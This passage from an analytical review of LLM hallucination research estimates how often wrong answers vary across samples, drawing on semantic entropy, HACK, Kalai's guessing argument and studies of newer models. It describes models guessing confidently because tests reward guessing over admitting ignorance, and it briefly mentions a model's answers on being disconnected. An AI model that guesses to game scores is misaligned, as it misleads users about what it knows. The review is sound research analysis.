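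Farquhar and colleagues also chose questions that would produce confabulations. Besides withholding the source passages, they used an early version of SQuAD that lacks the unanswerable questions added later. They write that those questions deliberately induce mistakes and so do not in practice cause confabulations. Both choices are sensible for testing a confabulation detector, but they raise the share of confabulations among the errors. A model that summarizes a report or answers from a supplied document may make different kinds of mistakes.

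### A minimum share

The published scores do support a firmer conclusion, by a different route. On wrong answers whose ten samples all agree, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5, as explained earlier. On the remaining errors it is at most 1. If p is the share of wrong answers on which the samples disagree, then

AUROC ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5

An average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 pairs of model and dataset requires p, the share of wrong answers on which the samples disagreed, to average at least 0.58.

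This minimum depends on GPT-3.5's clustering but not on how good the classifier was. The clustering sometimes separated answers that agreed, as in the BSkyB example. An error also counts as varying even if only one sample in ten differs.

### A rough estimate

The minimum assumes that semantic entropy ranks every varying error above every right answer, which it does not do in practice. A more realistic estimate needs its actual score on each kind of error. AUROC averages over the wrong answers, so

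overall AUROC = p × (AUROC on inconsistent errors) + (1 − p) × (AUROC on self-consistent errors)

Tan and colleagues measured both of the scores on the right. With their figures and an overall AUROC of 0.79, the equation gives these values of p:

| Model and collection | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors | Implied share of inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.52 | 67% |
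| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.45 | 74% |
| Mistral 12B, TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.45 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.44 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SciQ | 0.88 | 0.54 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 0.88 | 0.46 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SciQ | 0.82 | 0.48 | 90% |
| Mistral 12B, SciQ | 0.82 | 0.36 | 93% |

Most of the results are near three quarters. The two highest, for Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral on SciQ, don't necessarily mean that these models rarely repeat an error. Semantic entropy was worse at detecting inconsistent errors on SciQ, so the average could reach 0.79 only if nearly all errors were inconsistent. But the 0.79 comes from the Nature paper, which tested other models and did not include SciQ.

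For the same reason, the whole table is only illustrative. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5 and Farquhar and colleagues at 1, and a higher temperature turns some self-consistent errors into inconsistent ones. The equation also attributes every shortfall in the score to self-consistent errors, although poor clustering lowers the score too. When Nikitin and colleagues reran LLaMA 2 Chat 70B with a weaker clustering model, its average score fell to 0.70. Putting 0.70 into the equation gives shares from 44% to 74%, even though changing the clustering model does not change how often LLaMA repeats its mistakes.

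The category "inconsistent" is also broad, because one different answer among 15 samples is enough. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 15 samples include at least one different answer in 79% of cases. Tan and colleagues would therefore usually count the error as inconsistent, though few people would call an answer arbitrary if the model gives it nine times in ten.

### Errors that vary although the model has the answer

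Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. But even if three quarters of errors vary across repeated answers to the same question, a lack of knowledge does not necessarily cause all of those errors.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes errors in which a model gives the right answer substantial probability but still writes a wrong one. One cause is that a right answer can begin in several ways. If the answer is Saint Petersburg, for example, a model might give "Saint" a probability of 0.25, "St" 0.25 and "Moscow" 0.3. Half of the probability is on the right city, but a program that always takes the most probable token will write "Moscow". In the study, about 20% of these failures went wrong at the first token. In those cases, the most probable spelling of the right answer had a probability of only 0.26, about a third of the figure for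 comparable correct answers. In the other 80%, the opening fitted the right answer and the error came later.

Samples from the model in the example would split between Saint Petersburg and Moscow, and semantic entropy would correctly flag the error. But the model has the fact, so taking the most common meaning among the samples would usually fix the error. A model that had never seen the fact would need an outside source.

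*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a model gives the right answer on some tries and not on others. It put thousands of questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set based on Google searches, to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each question six times, once by choosing the most probable token at each step and five times at temperature 0.5.

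| Collection | Right all six times | Right some of the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% to 67% | 3% to 4% | 29% to 32% |
| Natural Questions | 31% to 35% | 5% | 60% to 64% |

The models gave at least one right answer to only 7% to 12% of the questions they got wrong at least once. The sotorasib pattern, in which the samples include the right answer, thus seems to be the exception, at least at this low temperature. Missing knowledge could explain why the models never got the other questions right, but so could learned misconceptions. The counts don't show whether the answers to those questions varied between samples. The researchers also required an exact match with the reference answer, which makes some correct answers look wrong.

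### Confident errors on facts the model can recall

The same study sorts errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. The names in the cells are the researchers' own.

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce the right answer | Hesitation | Certainty misalignment |
| The model cannot produce it | Informed hedging | Uninformed guess |

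The grid shows why the two descriptions of confabulation in the Nature paper cover different sets of errors. Errors caused by a lack of knowledge fill the bottom row, while errors that vary between samples fall mostly in the left column. Semantic entropy can flag only the errors in the left column.

Simhi's group has concentrated on the errors in the top right cell. Their earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), looked for these errors by taking questions that a model answered correctly all six times and asking them again after one of two altered introductions. In one, a student asks for help with a big school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, Alice and Bob are taking a hard test that they need only pass, and a guess is better than no answer. The paper measured how certain the model was of each new error using the probability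 of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy.

The researchers set each cutoff between certain and uncertain answers where it made the fewest mistakes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side, so a user relying on the cutoff would have missed them. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the larger Gemma's certainty in its wrong answers was at least as high as the smaller one's.

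If a model made a confident error after one introduction, it was more likely than chance to make one on the same question after the other, so these errors were not just noise. When confidence was measured with semantic entropy, the overlap between the two sets of confident errors was 7% to 27%, or two to six times what would be expected if they were selected at random from all the errors.

The obvious objection is that the researchers provoked the errors, since users rarely introduce a question with a misspelled story about two students. HACK partly answers this with milder prompts, some of which simply ask for accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The researchers also wrote 56 prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, which human raters judged neutral. With these, 9%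 to 43% of the errors on known facts were confident, depending on the model, the collection and the measure of certainty.

HACK also tested whether the models had stored the answers they failed to give. The researchers shifted a model's internal activations in the direction that separates correct answers from errors, which adds no new facts. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly. The gap supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although the shift left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

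The 10% to 40% and 9% to 43% figures are shares of the errors on facts that the model had just recalled six times out of six, not of all hallucinations. With the realistic prompts, the models got only 4% to 11% of those questions wrong. These errors make up roughly 4% to 10% of the total when counted together with the questions that the models never answered correctly. Even if 43% of them were confident, confident errors on known facts would be about 4% of all wrong answers. The much larger bottom row of the grid could contain many more confident errors, but the researchers deliberately left it out of this part of their work.

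Both papers also use the 2023 formula for semantic entropy, a plain average of logarithms, which OATML says works much less well than the formula in the Nature paper. Some of the errors they count as confident might not be counted that way under the newer formula.

### Why guesses persist

Kalai and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper that better training will not by itself remove errors that come from guessing, and their reasons fit the bottom row of the grid.

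Their argument links writing to a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that rarely wrote errors would do well on the test, so if the test is hard, the model must write errors. They prove that

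error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid statements per error) − δ

where δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For a birthday there is one valid date against 364 wrong ones, so the second term is tiny. A model that has never seen the date can do no better than chance and misclassifies half of the statements. The formula then puts its error rate close to 1.

If many birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. This inference comes from an estimator devised by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample. A model trained on that text will be asked about the missing birthdays and will have no information to answer with.

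This result has limits that matter when estimating how much of hallucination is confabulation. It applies to models that have just finished their first round of training, on text prediction. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are not inevitable after that, since a system could answer from a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the source of the argument, also found no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. The theory therefore does not explain invented citations, which are among the best-known hallucinations.

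According to the 2025 paper, models keep guessing after later training because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

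The theory does not establish whether a model's guesses vary between samples. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three tries, but further training can make a model give the same guess every time. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect errors from missing knowledge to persist, but weaker reason to expect semantic entropy to keep detecting them.

### How often newer models repeat their errors

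The most direct measurement is in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the American bank BNY. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of GPT (5.4, 5.1 and 4.1-mini) on seven sets of questions, usually with ten samples at temperature 1, and counted how often all the samples behind a wrong answer fell into a single cluster. This happened for 39% of wrong answers on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 99% on a set of financial summaries that the researchers wrote themselves. The share of errors that varied between samples therefore ranged from 1% to 61%.

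The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. The third column uses the same samples but measures by degrees how similar they are, with no clusters.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Entropy from graded similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and law knowledge | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA (several facts to combine) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.55 |
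| Long answers on regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten checks (reading the numbers) | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Semantic entropy was close to useless on four of the seven sets. The 99% figure overstates how often the models repeated themselves, though. Graded similarity reached 0.75 on the financial summaries, which should not have happened if the samples were identical in meaning. The samples did differ, but the clustering step missed the differences. Pawar and colleagues put two answers in one cluster if their embeddings were similar enough, and two summaries that differ in a single figure can have very similar embeddings. Bidirectional entailment, the Nature paper's test, should separate them. Pawar and colleagues also proposed rival methods, and their sets are small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

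The 39% figure has the opposite problem, because ambiguous questions have several valid answers, so samples vary for reasons other than ignorance. The figures most comparable to the Nature experiments probably lie between the two extremes, but the study did not test plain trivia questions without documents.

The results for mathematics are different. Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, but entropy over eight sampled answers still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Its AUROC, averaged over five collections of problems, was between 0.83 and 0.88 for all eight models. The answers were numbers, mathematical expressions or option letters, so this measure is close to discrete semantic entropy. By the same reasoning that gave the 58% minimum, the samples must have disagreed on at least 66% of the wrong answers. Reasoning made detection only slightly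 worse. For Qwen3 8B on the 500 math problems, agreement among the samples had an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without it. The models are open and have 7 to 32 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

On multiple-choice questions, larger models often repeat a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines many students' runs of GPT-4.1 on the same very hard science questions. In 28% of the distinct cases, every student's run was confidently wrong, and in 50% at least one was. On two questions whose correct answer was B, every run gave C, even though the prompts differed. Sampling noise cannot explain that, although Ding warns that a few questions may have faulty answer keys. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, the confident errors were often scattered across different wrong numbers.

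*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 practice questions correctly (about 12 errors). Taking a majority vote over five samples did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and the few errors of the leading models recurred in all five samples. Two small models, which got 57% and 63% right, gave far less consistent answers. A dozen errors on five-option questions is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a strong model's remaining errors are consistent across samples.

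Strong models can still be erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) shows Claude Sonnet 4 switching between options A and B on almost every sample when asked about being disconnected. The researchers picked this question for its unusually high variance, and it is not a factual one.

### What scale and abstention do to the share

Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. The share of errors that are confabulations therefore falls as models grow. Abstention should also lower this share, because a model that learns to say "I don't know" will presumably say it mostly where it would otherwise have guessed. Kim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors are then mainly confident ones, which uncertainty measures are least able to detect.

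To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 80 vary and 20 repeat. A larger model makes 40 varying errors and 20 repeated ones. Training then teaches it to decline half of the questions on which it would still have guessed.

| | Varying errors | Repeated errors | Share that varies | Expected AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
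| Original model | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Larger model | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0.74 |
| Larger model that abstains | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0.67 |

The last column uses Tan and colleagues' average scores, 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The last model is much better for the user because it makes 40 errors instead of 100, but semantic entropy is less useful for finding its errors.

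Kim and colleagues use "confident" to mean that the model expresses no doubt, and a model can state a different birthday each time without expressing any. Their label for confabulations ignores whether the wrong answers agreed with one another, so the fall from 36% to 4% described in the previous section does not show that varying errors became rarer. Abstention reduces the share of confabulations in the Nature paper's sense only if models decline the questions on which their samples would have disagreed. The tests that reward guessing give developers little reason to train for that.
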